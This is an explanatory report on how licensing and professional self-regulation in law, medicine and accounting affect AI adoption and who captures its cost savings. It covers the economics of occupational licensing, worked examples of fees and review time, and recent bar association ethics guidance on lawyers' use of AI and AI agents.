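# Professional Self-Regulation and the Pace of AI Adoption in Law, Medicine and Accounting

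## What do professional bodies control?

Under professional self-regulation, members of an occupation such as law, medicine or accounting help decide who may join it and what counts as proper work. The state backs their rules with law, so an outsider who does certain kinds of work for clients commits an offence. Legislators wrote these rules with human outsiders in mind, but the rules also affect companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which can now draft contracts, suggest diagnoses and check ledgers. The size of the effect depends on what each profession controls, and accounting controls a much narrower range of work than law or medicine.

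In this report, an occupation is guarded when only licence-holders may lawfully perform its core tasks for other people. These are called reserved tasks, and they include prescribing a drug and signing an audit opinion. Anyone who performs a reserved task for someone else without the licence commits unauthorized practice. The law generally lets people do the same things for themselves, which is called self-service.

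### Licences, certificates and the bodies behind them

Under the definitions behind the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*, government agencies issue licences, which give legal authority to work in an occupation, while private bodies issue certificates, which attest to knowledge or skill. A network engineer without a certificate may lose a job offer but can legally work.

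Job titles do not reliably show whether someone holds a licence, a private certificate or both. A certified public accountant (CPA) holds a licence, despite the name. A "board-certified" cardiologist holds a state medical licence and a private certificate in cardiology. The law would let any licensed physician treat hearts, but hospitals and insurers may not. The OECD background note *Competition and Regulation in the Professions and Occupations* (2024) treats an insurer's refusal to pay for anyone but a licensed specialist as reserving the work for those specialists in practice, even if the statute lets others do it.

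"Professional body" covers two kinds of organisation. A licensing board is a state body, usually made up mostly of practitioners, that grants and withdraws licences and disciplines the people who hold them. A private association of dues-paying members lobbies, publishes codes of ethics and drafts model rules, but it cannot take away anyone's right to work.

Medicine clearly separates regulation from professional membership. Every state has a medical board, while the American Medical Association (AMA) is a private association that doctors may choose to join. Accounting has the same split. State boards of accountancy license CPAs, the National Association of State Boards of Accountancy (NASBA) links those boards, and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) represents practitioners. The AICPA also writes the national licensing exam and, with NASBA, drafts a model statute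 that state legislatures adopt with changes.

In law, unlike medicine and accounting, the state supreme court admits and disciplines practitioners, usually through agencies it oversees. Many states also require lawyers to join a state bar, but membership in the national American Bar Association (ABA) is voluntary. The ABA's *Model Rules of Professional Conduct* replaced its 1969 code, which most state and federal jurisdictions had adopted. A model rule binds lawyers only after a court adopts it. So lawyers and doctors may treat a statement on AI from the ABA or the American Medical Association as advice, whereas breaking a rule from a state supreme court or medical board can end a career.

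### Entry, conduct and ownership

Professional rules come in three kinds. Entry rules set the degree, exam and supervised experience a newcomer needs. In the United States, individual states set most of these rules. Hartley and Kleiner, economists who study licensing, note in ProMarket that a lawyer licensed in one state cannot necessarily practise in another. A company that wants to offer a service reserved for licensed professionals across the country therefore deals with about fifty regulators.

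Conduct rules govern people already admitted to a profession. The OECD lists limits on advertising, fees and discounts, and requirements to carry liability insurance. The older duties to be competent, keep clients' secrets and supervise assistants matter more for AI.

Ownership rules, which decide who may hold a stake in a firm, are strictest in law. Under the Missouri Supreme Court's *Supreme Court Rules*, which follow the ABA's model on this point, a lawyer may not practise in a for-profit firm in which a nonlawyer owns any interest, serves as a director or officer, or has the right to direct a lawyer's professional judgment. (A dead lawyer's estate may keep the lawyer's shares for a reasonable time.) The official comment justifies the related limits on fee-sharing as protecting lawyers' independence. Taylor Poppe, in *Law Jobs*, argues that such limits have also blocked outside investment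 and entrenched a business model built around lawyers. Arizona has dropped its restrictions on fee-sharing, and Utah runs a regulatory sandbox, which waives chosen rules for a company during a limited, monitored trial.

Medicine and accounting have looser ownership rules than law. Many states bar ordinary companies from practising medicine or employing doctors to do so, though exceptions for hospitals and management companies are common. Accounting firms can generally take outside owners as long as CPAs keep a majority. The difference matters for software because someone has to pay for it up front. The OECD asks whether limits on how professional firms may organise themselves give them the right incentives to invest heavily in new technology.

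### What the law reserves in each profession

| | Only a licence-holder may do this for others | Open to anyone | Self-service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Advise on a person's own legal position; represent that person in court | General legal information, blank forms | Yes: people may write their own wills and argue their own cases |
| Medicine | Diagnose, treat, prescribe | General health information | Yes, except for prescription drugs |
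| Accounting | Sign an audit opinion or a similar formal assurance on accounts | Bookkeeping, consulting, most tax preparation | Yes for books and tax returns; no for audits |

In law, the difficulty is defining "advice". Taylor Poppe notes that a broad definition, together with the ban on unauthorized practice, has helped keep lawyers the dominant source of legal help. A website may explain how eviction works, but it is probably giving legal advice if it tells a particular tenant what to file and when. Chatbots give that kind of individual guidance by default.

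The field reserved for licence-holders is even wider in medicine than in law, but many more occupations share it. Taylor Poppe counted the occupations in the US census. In 1880 it listed only lawyers in law and four occupations in medicine. By 1990 it listed lawyers and judges in law and twenty-five occupations in medicine. The government's 2018 classification has six legal occupations and forty-six kinds of healthcare practitioner and technician, not counting support staff. Part of the gap exists because medicine is the larger field, so its small occupations are more likely to be listed separately. Even so, medicine has long experience of handing tasks from doctors to nurses, physician assistants and technicians, and law has little.

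Of the three professions, accounting reserves the least work for its members. Anyone may keep a company's books or advise it on its finances, and in most states anyone may prepare tax returns for pay after obtaining an identification number from the federal tax agency. The reserved work is essentially the audit, in which an accountant examines a company's financial statements and gives a formal opinion on whether they are fair, along with a few similar reports. Many companies need an audit, though, because securities law requires listed companies to publish audited accounts and lenders often ask private firms for them. A company cannot audit itself, because the opinion is useful only if it comes from an independent outsider.

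### How many workers hold a licence

In 2025, 21.6 percent of employed Americans held a licence, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and a further 2.5 percent held only a certificate. The licensed share was 71.3 percent among healthcare practitioners and technicians and 59.8 percent in legal occupations, a group that also includes paralegals and clerks. The bureau's table does not list accountants separately but includes them in business and financial operations, where the share was 17.3 percent. Many accountants neither have nor need a licence. The share was 6.4 percent in computer and mathematical jobs, the only major group in which more people held just a certificate than a licence.

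These shares represent about 35 million licence-holders, of whom roughly 7.4 million are healthcare practitioners and technicians and only about 1.1 million work in legal occupations. Licensed teachers and other education workers outnumber those in legal occupations by more than four to one.

Licensing rates in other countries are broadly similar on average but vary widely. *Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations* (Hartley and Kleiner, 2026) combined existing and new surveys to cover 44 countries. The typical country licenses about a quarter of its workforce, with the share ranging from 14 percent in Denmark to 42.5 percent in India. According to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2026), the United States licenses a larger share of its workers than Britain, France, Italy or Sweden, but a smaller share than Germany or Japan.

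Hartley and Kleiner rely on workers' own reports, and their surveys focus on the formal sector, which is a serious limit in a country like India, where much work happens outside it. The American figure counts people who hold a licence, whether or not their present job requires one. None of the figures measure how strict licensing is, so Germany and Denmark could license the same share of workers and still reserve quite different tasks for them.

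### Why licences arose

American licensing was weak for much of the nineteenth century. Private medical societies "licensed" doctors, but practising without their approval was not a crime. The only penalty was that unlicensed doctors had no legal way to recover unpaid fees. Individual courts admitted lawyers. Late in the century, states began to pass laws that set minimum qualifications and gave a state agency the power to enforce them, with medicine and law among the first professions covered.

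In *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States*, Carollo, Hicks and colleagues (2025) used state and federal legislation from 1870 to 2020 to record when each of the 48 contiguous states began regulation for more than 250 occupations. The share of workers in licensed occupations rose from about 6 percent in 1950 to about 23 percent in 2020. If states had passed no new licensing laws after 1950, the shift of employment towards services would still have raised the share to about 12 percent.

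The economists' explanation combines public and private motives. The public motive is to protect consumers from risk. The economists used written task descriptions to score occupations on how serious an error would be, how complex the work is and how closely workers deal with the public. Higher-scoring occupations were more likely to require a licence and tended to require one earlier. Over time, though, licensing spread to work where the case for protecting consumers is weaker.

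The private motive for regulation is protection from competition. It is hard to show that competition leads to regulation, because crowded occupations may differ from others in many ways. Carollo and colleagues therefore used the settlement patterns and trades of European immigrants to predict which local occupations would face a surge of newcomers for reasons unrelated to licensing. Occupations more exposed to these surges were more likely to become regulated.

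Among nine large occupations, including physicians, lawyers and accountants, the chance that a state regulated the occupation also rose by more than 20 percentage points within five years of the founding of a state professional association. The founding of a national association had no detectable direct effect. The state associations may not have caused all of this increase, because practitioners who already wanted licensing had good reason to found an association. Market size also mattered before 1940, probably because a few practitioners could not cover a new regulator's fixed costs.

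States rarely repeal licences, which is perhaps the most useful finding for anyone thinking about AI. They permanently repealed fewer than 5 percent of the policies in the database, and some of those repeals, for horseshoers, ore assayers and watchmakers, came after the occupation had nearly disappeared. States eventually replaced more than half of their certification and registration laws, which are milder, with licences. This record suggests that a technology that makes a licence look unnecessary is unlikely to lead to its repeal quickly.

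### Why "self-regulation" is only partly accurate

Practitioners fill most seats on the boards and write most of the model rules, so the term "self-regulation" is partly accurate. The OECD recommends that countries separate regulating a profession from representing it, to avoid conflicts of interest. But the profession's power is delegated. The same Missouri Supreme Court rules that describe lawyers as "largely self-governing" place ultimate authority over them largely in the courts. Taylor Poppe notes that legislatures and federal agencies also have authority over the profession.

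Most states require would-be lawyers to hold a degree from an ABA-accredited law school, according to the ABA Journal. The council that accredits schools is independent of the association and depends on recognition by the US Department of Education. In January 2026 the Texas Supreme Court took over law school approval from the ABA, according to Bloomberg Government's *Texas Supreme Court Takes Over Law School Accreditation From ABA* (2026). Florida's high court then opened its bar exam to graduates of schools without ABA approval. *Why All the Controversy Over ABA Accreditation of Law Schools?* (Wendel, 2026) quotes the Federal Trade Commission's letter in support, which objected that practising lawyers dominate the ABA and gain from a smaller supply of lawyers. By November the council was loosening its standards on faculty and in-person teaching while it waited for a federal decision on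 its status, according to *ABA Legal Ed council votes to loosen faculty, course requirements* (Hill, 2026).

Government also controls parts of medicine and accounting. State legislatures define medical practice by statute and decide how much nurse practitioners may do without a doctor. Doctors who prescribe controlled drugs need a federal registration as well as a state licence. In accounting, Congress responded to the Enron scandal in 2002 by transferring authority over audit standards for listed companies from the AICPA to a new board under the Securities and Exchange Commission.

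### Five ways the law requires a human

A licence is one of several devices that keep a person in the loop. Rinehart (2026), in *Human-by-Law*, an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, sorts them into five:

- Who may act. Only a licence-holder may perform the task at all.
- Who must be present. American freight trains must carry two crew members, where some European trains run with one.
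- Who decides. Software may summarise the evidence and recommend, but a doctor must make the final diagnosis.
- Who controls the machine. A commercial aircraft needs a pilot and a copilot even when the autopilot does most of the flying.
- Who is responsible. Corporate officers must certify regulatory filings, and a broker-dealer must supervise its trading algorithms.

Rinehart considers the first the strongest form of exclusion, because a machine cannot qualify for a licence on its own. The other four allow a great deal of automation, as long as a person is still employed or signs the work. Reserved tasks in law, medicine and accounting usually fall under several of the five at once. An audit opinion, for example, needs a CPA to act, decide and answer for the result.

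Most disputes about AI in the professions concern the difference between supervised AI use and autonomous AI services. In supervised use, the software does part of the work and a licence-holder reviews it and answers for it. This fits existing law fairly well, because paralegals, medical assistants and junior auditors have long worked this way, and the licence-holder's approval makes the work legally valid. In an autonomous service, the software performs a task reserved for licence-holders, and no licence-holder approves each case. This is unauthorized practice unless a state has made an exception. Courts have been reluctant to read the old statutes narrowly for new tools. Rinehart cites a federal court in North Carolina that upheld the state's restriction on a drone operator, whose maps and models counted as surveying and so required a surveyor's licence.

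## How can a licence slow AI, and who gets the savings?

The line between supervised AI use and autonomous AI services decides who may earn money from the technology, and a small example shows how much is at stake. A lawyer handles a matter in 10 hours at $300 an hour, so the client pays $3,000. An AI system takes over 8 of those hours. Checking its work adds 1 hour, which leaves the lawyer with 3 hours, or $900 of labour. Somebody could be $2,100 better off. (The software costs something too, but probably little next to $2,100, and the arithmetic below mostly ignores it.)

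Licensing can prevent savings from AI, or it can influence whether they go to the lawyer or the client. Economists expect different results depending on what they think licences are for.

### Protecting clients, or protecting incumbents

Kenneth Arrow's 1963 article on the economics of medical care began with the problem that patients cannot judge a treatment beforehand and often cannot judge it afterwards, since some people recover after bad care and others die after good care. Arrow saw licensing as one of the arrangements societies adopt to deal with this problem. Economists call such services credence goods, and the OECD gives the difficulty of judging their quality as a main reason for regulating professions.

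In 1979, Hayne Leland explained how a minimum standard can keep good professionals in a market. If clients cannot tell a good lawyer from a bad one, they will pay only for an average one. The best lawyers can earn more elsewhere, so they leave, the average drops, and clients offer less again. A legal minimum standard can stop this decline, but Leland warned that a profession that sets its own standard will probably set it too high, because a higher standard means fewer competitors.

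Milton Friedman thought the purpose of licensing was to keep out competitors. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), he argued that it cuts supply and raises prices, to the benefit of people already in the trade. He preferred certification, which leaves clients free to hire someone without it. In 1971, George Stigler extended the argument to regulation in general. He argued that industries seek regulation and tend to get it on their own terms, because a few thousand practitioners with a lot to lose organise more easily than millions of clients who each lose a little. Friedman's case persuaded many economists but few legislators, according to a Hoover Institution (2026) podcast.

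Both accounts can be true of the same law. Conversable Economist uses the phrase "Baptists and bootleggers", after the two groups that supported limits on alcohol, one for moral reasons and the other for profit. The history of American licensing laws told above also shows both motives. But the accounts differ on the hour of checking in the example. For Arrow, that hour may be what the client most needs to buy, while Friedman would ask why the client isn't allowed to decline it.

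### What licences do to pay, jobs and quality

Minnesota licenses dental assistants and Wisconsin does not. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2019) used many such differences to compare similar workers across states and occupations. Moving an occupation in a state from wholly unlicensed to wholly licensed raised wages by 15 percent and hours per worker by 3 percent, but cut employment by 29 percent.

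They estimated that, on balance, licensing destroyed about 12 percent of the occupation's surplus, the total value that workers and clients get from trading those services. Workers bore about 70 percent of the loss and consumers about 30 percent. Workers lost more because newcomers have to pay for the required training, and higher wages made up only about 60 percent of what it cost them. Workers lobby for licensing despite this loss, but where a new law exempts people already in the job, those people get the higher wage without the cost of training.

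Consumers were willing to pay more for licensed work, enough to offset 80 percent of the price rise. This is evidence for the view that licensing protects consumers, but it assumes that what people will pay measures what the service is worth to them. That assumption is least safe for Arrow's patient, who cannot judge the treatment.

Kleiner and Soltas say their results are uninformative about doctors and lawyers, because every state licenses both and there is no unlicensed state to compare against. The same is true of certified public accountants. Still, the 15 percent premium is useful for comparison. If it applied to the lawyer in the example, the unlicensed rate would be about $261 an hour, and the licence would be worth about $390 on a 10-hour matter. The AI saving on the same matter is $2,100, more than five times as much, so a professional body that fought hard over an ordinary licence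 premium has a much bigger reason to fight over AI.

Licensing also affects people outside the licensed job. Dodini (2023), in *The Spillover Effects of Labor Regulations on the Structure of Earnings*, compared workers on either side of state borders. Dodini's summary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, puts the licence premium at about 8 percent, lower than Kleiner and Soltas's figure but within the 6 to 19 percent that Hartley and Kleiner found across 44 countries. When the share of licensed workers in jobs with similar skills rose by 10 percentage points, earnings fell by 1.6 to 2.3 percent, probably because workers had fewer other jobs they could move to. A restaurant can pay a waiter less if the waiter cannot easily become a barber. By analogy, a paralegal with good AI tools who is not allowed to sell advice directly has to accept what law firms offer.

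The protection account is weakest on quality. Janna Johnson reviewed the research for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. Her abstract, which appears in Taylor (2026), *Winter 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online*, concludes that the costs of licensing exceed the benefits "at least in some cases", but that poor data and the wide variation in licensing rules limit what policymakers can learn from the research. Miron (2026), in *Freeing Workers to Work*, goes further than the abstract by citing the review for the unqualified claim that the evidence does not support the quality argument.

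Studies of whether licensing improves quality have mixed results. In the OECD's survey of them, Air Force recruits from states with stricter dental licensing had no better teeth, but the introduction of licences for midwives cut American maternal mortality by 6 to 7 percent. The few studies of a licence's first introduction, mostly from the early twentieth century, are more likely to find gains. On a modern home-repair platform, customers responded to reviews but gave little weight to whether the worker had a licence. The OECD also notes that extra training may matter only in a few hard cases with serious consequences, which averages will not pick up. This difficulty applies strongly to medicine and law.

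Accounting offers a direct test of tightening. States raised the education requirement for new CPAs to 150 credit hours, about a year more than a normal degree. According to *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality*, the change cut the number of entrants. Accountants who came in under it earned more, were no likelier to win promotion, and left public accounting faster. Its conclusion is that the rule raised the profession's rents without drastically improving quality. (Rent here means income above what it would take to keep someone doing the work.)

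For doctors, the best evidence is about supply. Gottlieb and Nicholson, whom Conversable Economist quotes, report that between 1980 and 2025 the American population grew by 50 percent and the population over 64 by 140 percent, while first-year places in MD-granting schools grew by 34 percent. In 2025 there were 2.3 applicants for every place. The United States has 2.7 practising physicians per 1,000 people, against an OECD average of 3.8. The count of places leaves out osteopathic schools, which also train physicians, so it overstates the shortage of places. Even so, doctors' time is scarce, and a technology that frees some of it should be valuable.

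### How the rules reach AI

A ban on autonomous services rules out the cheapest version of the example. A company whose software does the 8 hours of work well may still be unable to sell the result to a client as legal advice, though it can sell to lawyers or to people acting for themselves. The technology's spread then depends largely on how keen lawyers are to use it. In Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise*, Rebecca Allensworth, who studies licensing boards, recalls that they also resisted telemedicine for a long time, until Covid made their arguments hard to sustain.

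Mandatory sign-off by a licence-holder sets a minimum amount of labour. Here it takes 1 hour. A court that expected the lawyer to reread every source might turn that into 4 hours, which would bring the total to 6 hours and cut the saving from $2,100 to $1,200. A bare signature would take five minutes but would hardly protect anyone, and the client cannot easily tell it from a real review. *The Institutional Window* (2026) explains that AI makes this harder because its output looks uniformly good, so nobody can see whether the professional who approved it could have caught a mistake. The skill of catching mistakes comes from working through cases, and it fades in people who only approve them.

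Personal liability can slow adoption, because a lawyer who does not know the error rate has good reason to wait. Suppose that in 1 matter out of 100 an AI error slips past the lawyer and leads to a $50,000 claim. That adds $500 to the expected cost of each matter and reduces the saving to $1,600. At 5 matters out of 100, the added expected cost is $2,500, which is more than the whole saving.

The same liability can persuade a client to accept the work. A client who cannot judge a contract can sue the lawyer who signed it, and the lawyer probably has insurance. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) argues that when customers cannot easily verify work, a provider that can defend its work is not interchangeable with one that cannot, even if both use the same technology. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a similar result for suppliers. Where liability is weak, companies that deploy AI check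 too little. Strict liability or compulsory insurance makes them pay for checking and favours firms with enough capital to absorb a loss. So a hospital or a bank may well buy AI-assisted work sooner from a licensed firm than from a start-up with no assets. This helps only if distrust held the buyer back, and not if the buyer already trusted the software and wanted a lower price.

Ownership limits can slow AI by restricting who may invest in law firms. If a firm built its own system for $2 million and recovered $2,100 a matter, it would need about 950 matters to cover the cost. That would take a firm with 200 suitable matters a year nearly five years. An outside investor could spread the cost over many firms, but in most states may not own a share of any of them. Firms can partly avoid this obstacle by renting software by the month from a company that outside investors can own. The limits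 still constrain a business that wants to redesign the whole service around AI and keep the resulting profit.

Clients also limit the use of AI. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) models a legal market in which the client decides, matter by matter, whether the firm may use AI. Zhang and colleagues work for micro1, a company that publishes tests of legal AI. In the model, the client agrees if the expected benefit is larger than the perceived risk, which grows with the value at stake. If the perceived risk is 1 percent of that value, a client who receives the whole $2,100 saving will allow AI on matters worth up to $210,000, while a client who receives only $210 will allow it on matters worth up to $21,000. A firm that keeps the saving therefore gives its clients less reason to allow AI. The paper treats the link between high stakes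 and AI bans as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

### Who gets the $2,100

Pass-through is the share of a cost saving that reaches clients as lower prices. It can vary widely for the same 8 hours of AI work.

| | Client pays | Firm earns above $300 an hour | Client saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The fee stays where it was | $3,000 | $2,100 | $0 |
| (b) Licensed firms compete the fee down | $900 | $0 | $2,100 |
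| (c) Anyone may sell the AI's work, and the client hires a lawyer only for the 2 hours AI cannot do | $600 plus software | $0 | Almost $2,400 |

Case (a) needs a fixed fee and clients who cannot easily shop around. The firm then earns $1,000 for each of its 3 hours. Since $300 an hour was enough before, the extra $700 is rent. Limits on advertising make this outcome more likely by making prices harder to compare, as do minimum fees, which stop rivals from undercutting. Italy brought back a form of minimum fee for a broad set of professions in 2023. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, describes the general pattern, in which the supply of credentials holds the price up while the cost of producing the work collapses. Lovén expects the resulting rents to be politically unstable, which is plausible but so far a prediction.

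Case (b) looks like the textbook result, but it depends on how much extra work clients want. At 3 hours a matter instead of 10, the same lawyers can handle 3.3 times as many matters, and licensing keeps the number of lawyers from growing quickly. If a 1 percent price cut brings in 1 percent more work, clients buy 3.3 times as many matters at $900 each, and the lawyers still earn $300 an hour.

If clients were twice as responsive to price, at $900 they would want about 11 times as many matters, far more than the lawyers could take on. The price would settle near $1,640, lawyers would earn almost $550 an hour, and clients would get about 65 percent of the saving. Firms would still compete fully, but the limited number of licences would keep the price above $900. If clients were half as responsive, lawyers would run short of work and the price would drop below $900 until some of them left. A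 cap on entry therefore holds prices up most where many people want help but cannot now afford it, which is also where cheaper help would do the most good.

In case (c) the client could save more by skipping the lawyer entirely, but would then bear the risk. Whether that is a mistake depends on the stakes. With $50,000 to lose, a $300 hour of checking is worth buying if it lowers the chance of the loss by more than 0.6 percentage points. A client who knew the error rate could work this out, but Arrow argued that most clients do not know it and that some would skip a check they ought to buy. Software sellers may also keep part of the saving if few of them compete, so removing the licence does not guarantee that clients receive all of it.

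Even then, some prices could rise. In Zhang and colleagues' model, an expensive firm faces cheaper rivals, and AI improves what the rivals offer. The clients who care most about price move to the rivals. Those who stay are less sensitive to price, so the firm does best by charging them more. In an invented example, the firm would charge $500 above cost if it served only price-sensitive clients and $2,000 above cost if it served only loyal ones. With its work split evenly between them, the model's formula gives a markup of $800. If price-sensitive work falls to a quarter of the total, the markup rises to about $1,140. This result assumes that the rivals' fee and the firm's own use of AI stay fixed. If the firm adopts AI too, its lower costs push its price down. Still, because competition can itself raise fees at the top of a profession, rising fees there are poor evidence that licensing is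 blocking competition.

Clients can also do the work themselves, which limits case (a). Zhang and colleagues model a person who may hire a lawyer, self-represent or give up the claim. Suppose a lawyer wins 80 percent of the time and charges $3,000, while a person acting alone wins half the time and puts in effort worth $1,000. Acting alone is then the best choice for claims worth between $2,000 and about $6,700. If AI cuts the effort to $200 and the fee stays at $3,000, the range widens to between $400 and about $9,300. If the fee also falls to $900, the top of the range is only about $2,300. A lawyer who keeps the whole saving therefore loses clients with claims at the upper end. Many of the people who newly represent themselves have claims at the lower end and would never have hired anyone.

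Companies have a similar choice because they can employ their own lawyers. Suppose an in-house team costs $200,000 a year plus $1,000 per matter, and an outside firm charges $3,000 per matter. The team breaks even at 100 matters a year. If AI cuts the in-house cost to $300 per matter and outside firms keep their fee at $3,000, the team breaks even at about 74 matters. If outside firms lower their fee to $900, it breaks even at about 333. The threat of losing the work can be enough to make outside firms lower their fees. A company cannot audit itself, so pressure on audit fees has to come from other audit firms.

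### The limit on output per professional

Suppose a matter takes a professional T hours and a human must do a share s of the work. Even if AI does the rest instantly and for free, the professional still spends sT hours on each matter. In H working hours, the professional could finish H/T matters before AI and at most H/(sT) with it, so output can rise by at most a factor of 1/s.

In the example the human share is 3 hours out of 10, so the limit is about 3.3. It would be 5 without the hour of checking, and under 1.7 with the 4 hours of checking that a strict court might require. A better model cannot raise these figures unless it takes over some of the other 2 human hours or shortens the review. The limit is 10 at a human share of a tenth and 100 at a hundredth, so small changes in what counts as adequate review matter more as AI improves.

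The limit applies to each professional and to a fixed kind of work. A state can get past it by admitting more people to the profession or by allowing an autonomous service, where s is zero. Charles Jones makes a similar argument about the whole economy in an essay abstracted in Taylor (2026), *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online*. Desktop computers now have 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive, because people still have to decide what to compute. Jones calls the tasks that limit overall output "weak links". The law can keep a reserved task as a weak link after the technical reason for it has gone.

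### When hourly billing weakens the motive to adopt

A firm that charges $300 an hour bills $3,000 for a matter that takes 10 hours without AI, and $900 if AI cuts the work to 3 hours. If other clients are waiting, the lawyer can bill them for the 7 hours saved, and the firm's income does not change. If the lawyer can fill only half of those hours, the firm takes in $1,950 instead of $3,000. Salaries and rent stay the same in the short run, so nearly all of the $1,050 difference comes out of profit. Hourly billing therefore weakens the motive to adopt AI most in firms that are short of work. A busy firm is roughly indifferent, and would gain if it could also raise its hourly rate. To earn $3,000 from the 3 hours alone, it would have to charge $1,000 an hour, and clients may object.

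Competition makes the $900 more attractive, because a firm that refuses to use AI may earn nothing if a rival offers to handle the same matter for a flat $1,500. The billing method therefore delays adoption mainly when clients do not ask for other bids or have no cheaper firm to go to, which are the same conditions that produce case (a).

Other ways of charging have different effects. A lawyer paid a share of the winnings bears the cost of every hour, and so gains from saving time. An accountant with a fixed audit fee also gains, until the fee is renegotiated. A doctor paid per visit can see more patients, while a salaried doctor gets no direct reward, though the hospital might. Licensing doesn't create these differences, but it limits how many competitors can enter and charge differently.

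### What each account predicts

A professional body would accept supervised AI use and oppose autonomous AI services whether it wanted to protect the public or its members' incomes. Finding this pattern in bar opinions or medical board statements therefore does little to show which motive the body has.

Low-risk work is a better test of whether the rules protect clients or incumbents. If they protect clients, they should be loosest where mistakes do little harm or are easy to spot, and they should loosen further as evidence of safety builds up. The amount of review they require should also rise with the danger. If they protect incumbents, professional bodies can be expected to resist autonomous services even for simple forms and routine renewals, provided enough members earn a living from them, and to care less about risky uses that keep a licence-holder in charge. A duty to review everything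 at the same length, or to sign without being expected to read, would suit incumbents better.

The other test is what happens to prices and harm. Where a state lets sellers without a licence offer the AI's work, Friedman and Stigler would expect lower prices and no clear rise in harm. Arrow and Leland would expect some clients to suffer from mistakes they could not see, and others to keep paying for a licensed professional even though the law no longer required it. Where the rules stay the same, falling hours with steady fees would suggest that professionals are collecting rent, but only if demand has not grown, because a rush of new clients can also keep fees up.

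## How have bar associations and courts responded to AI?

American bar associations let lawyers use AI for most of their work, provided that a lawyer checks the result and takes responsibility for it. They are much less willing to let a company sell legal help without a lawyer, and nearly every state still prohibits nonlawyers from owning law firms. Both theories of licensing predict this pattern, so details such as how the bars treat low-risk work and whether users of unlicensed services complain are better evidence for deciding between the two theories.

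### Checking, secrecy and AI agents

Michigan's bar issued an ethics opinion on AI in October 2023, and California's published guidance the next month. By 2025, the Alaska Bar Association could cite documents from twelve other jurisdictions in its own opinion. The most influential guidance is the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. It explains what lawyers' existing rules require when they use generative AI, and creates no new duties.

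Under Opinion 512, a lawyer must know roughly what a model can do and how it fails, but not how it works. How much the lawyer must check the output depends on the tool and the task. The lawyer needs a client's informed consent before entering the client's information into a system that learns from its users, and a stock sentence in the engagement letter is not enough.

The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) replaced the 2023 version, and the Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026) set out best practices under Alabama's existing rules.

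| | ABA, 2024 | California, 2026 | Alabama, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | As much as the tool and the task call for | Review every output; more oversight as the system acts more independently | Substantive review; check every citation in a legal database |
| Client secrets | Informed consent before using a tool that learns from its users | Informed consent where the tool carries a material risk | Prefer paid, closed systems; consent where risk remains |
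| Telling the client | If the client asks, or if AI will shape an important decision | Consider it, and follow the client's own limits on AI | Consider it, and answer honestly if asked |
| Delegation | Supervise the work as one would an assistant's | No legal advice or court filing without meaningful review by a lawyer | Never delegate judgment, negotiation or strategy |

The Alabama bar compares an AI draft to a first-year associate's first draft, which needs more than proofreading, and recommends that a second lawyer or a senior paralegal review AI-assisted briefs. In the example of the 10-hour matter, an hour of review by a second lawyer would cut the saving from $2,100 to $1,800 and lower the ceiling on each lawyer's output from 3.3 times the old level to 2.5. A firm may ignore a best practice, but a lawyer facing a malpractice claim would rather have followed it and kept the records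 Alabama suggests, showing what each tool did and how somebody verified it.

The newest rules concern AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps without waiting for instructions. The Alabama bar gives the example of an agent that notices a new case file, drafts a response to the other side's request for documents, emails it to the client and puts the deadline in the calendar. It wants a documented human check before an agent acts on a client's matter. The California bar forbids lawyers from letting an agent file documents or communicate with a court on its own. The bar addressed agents because the state's supreme court asked it to in August 2025, according to a State Bar of California staff report. It has also proposed amending the conduct rules themselves.

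Florida may go further. *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026) describes a proposed opinion under which AI agents should never take depositions (sworn interviews of witnesses before trial), negotiate claims or do anything else that calls for a lawyer's own judgment. Under the proposal, clients should know when they are talking to a program and when an agent is recording them. Lawyers should also warn clients that the clients' own chats with an outside AI service may not be privileged, so the other side might be able to obtain them. The Florida Bar's ethics review committee was due to vote on the proposal in the week of 7 December 2026. If it approves, the board of governors would probably hold a final vote in the spring.

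The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the longest document, at 96 pages. The association's governing body approved it on 31 October. It has separate guidelines for agents, for AI that records conversations and for systems that deal with the public. The association's aims, quoted in Katz's *Guidelines on artificial intelligence issued for lawyers* (2026), include keeping legal decisions "in human hands" and avoiding unauthorized practice. *New York Bar Tells Lawyers*, an article by the compliance-software company Captain Compliance, points out that the guidelines do not amend New York's conduct rules. A New York City Bar committee wants more uniformity and has asked for a national framework in the ABA's Model Rules, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*.

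If these rules exist to protect clients, they should require more review when the risk is greater. Opinion 512 does this. California ties oversight to how independently the system acts, which is a rough proxy for risk. Florida's ban on negotiation by AI agents does not seem to vary with the stakes, so it would treat a dispute over a $300 rental deposit like a merger. That is hard to explain as client protection, since a person with a $300 dispute will usually have no lawyer.

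The best defence of the stricter rules is that clients are paying for judgment, as Techdirt's *Not Ready For Prime Time* (2026) argues. The article urges caution because AI output is unreliable and AI tools tend to store and reuse private data. It also questions whether in-house lawyers who hire only firms that use AI are serving their employers. The worry about data is sound, but a contract can deal with most of it. The worry about judgment is stronger for trial strategy than for a standard lease, where many clients would accept an adequate answer if it were cheap.

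The conduct rules can also push lawyers towards AI. The Alabama bar expects skill with it to become part of basic competence, and a lawyer who took ten hours over something that competent colleagues did in three would then have to justify the extra time. The New York association also encourages legal-aid groups to use AI. *New Guidelines for Using AI To Aid Civil Legal Service Organizations* (Melnitsky, 2026) describes a report in which the association recommended ways for these groups to become more productive and cut administrative work.

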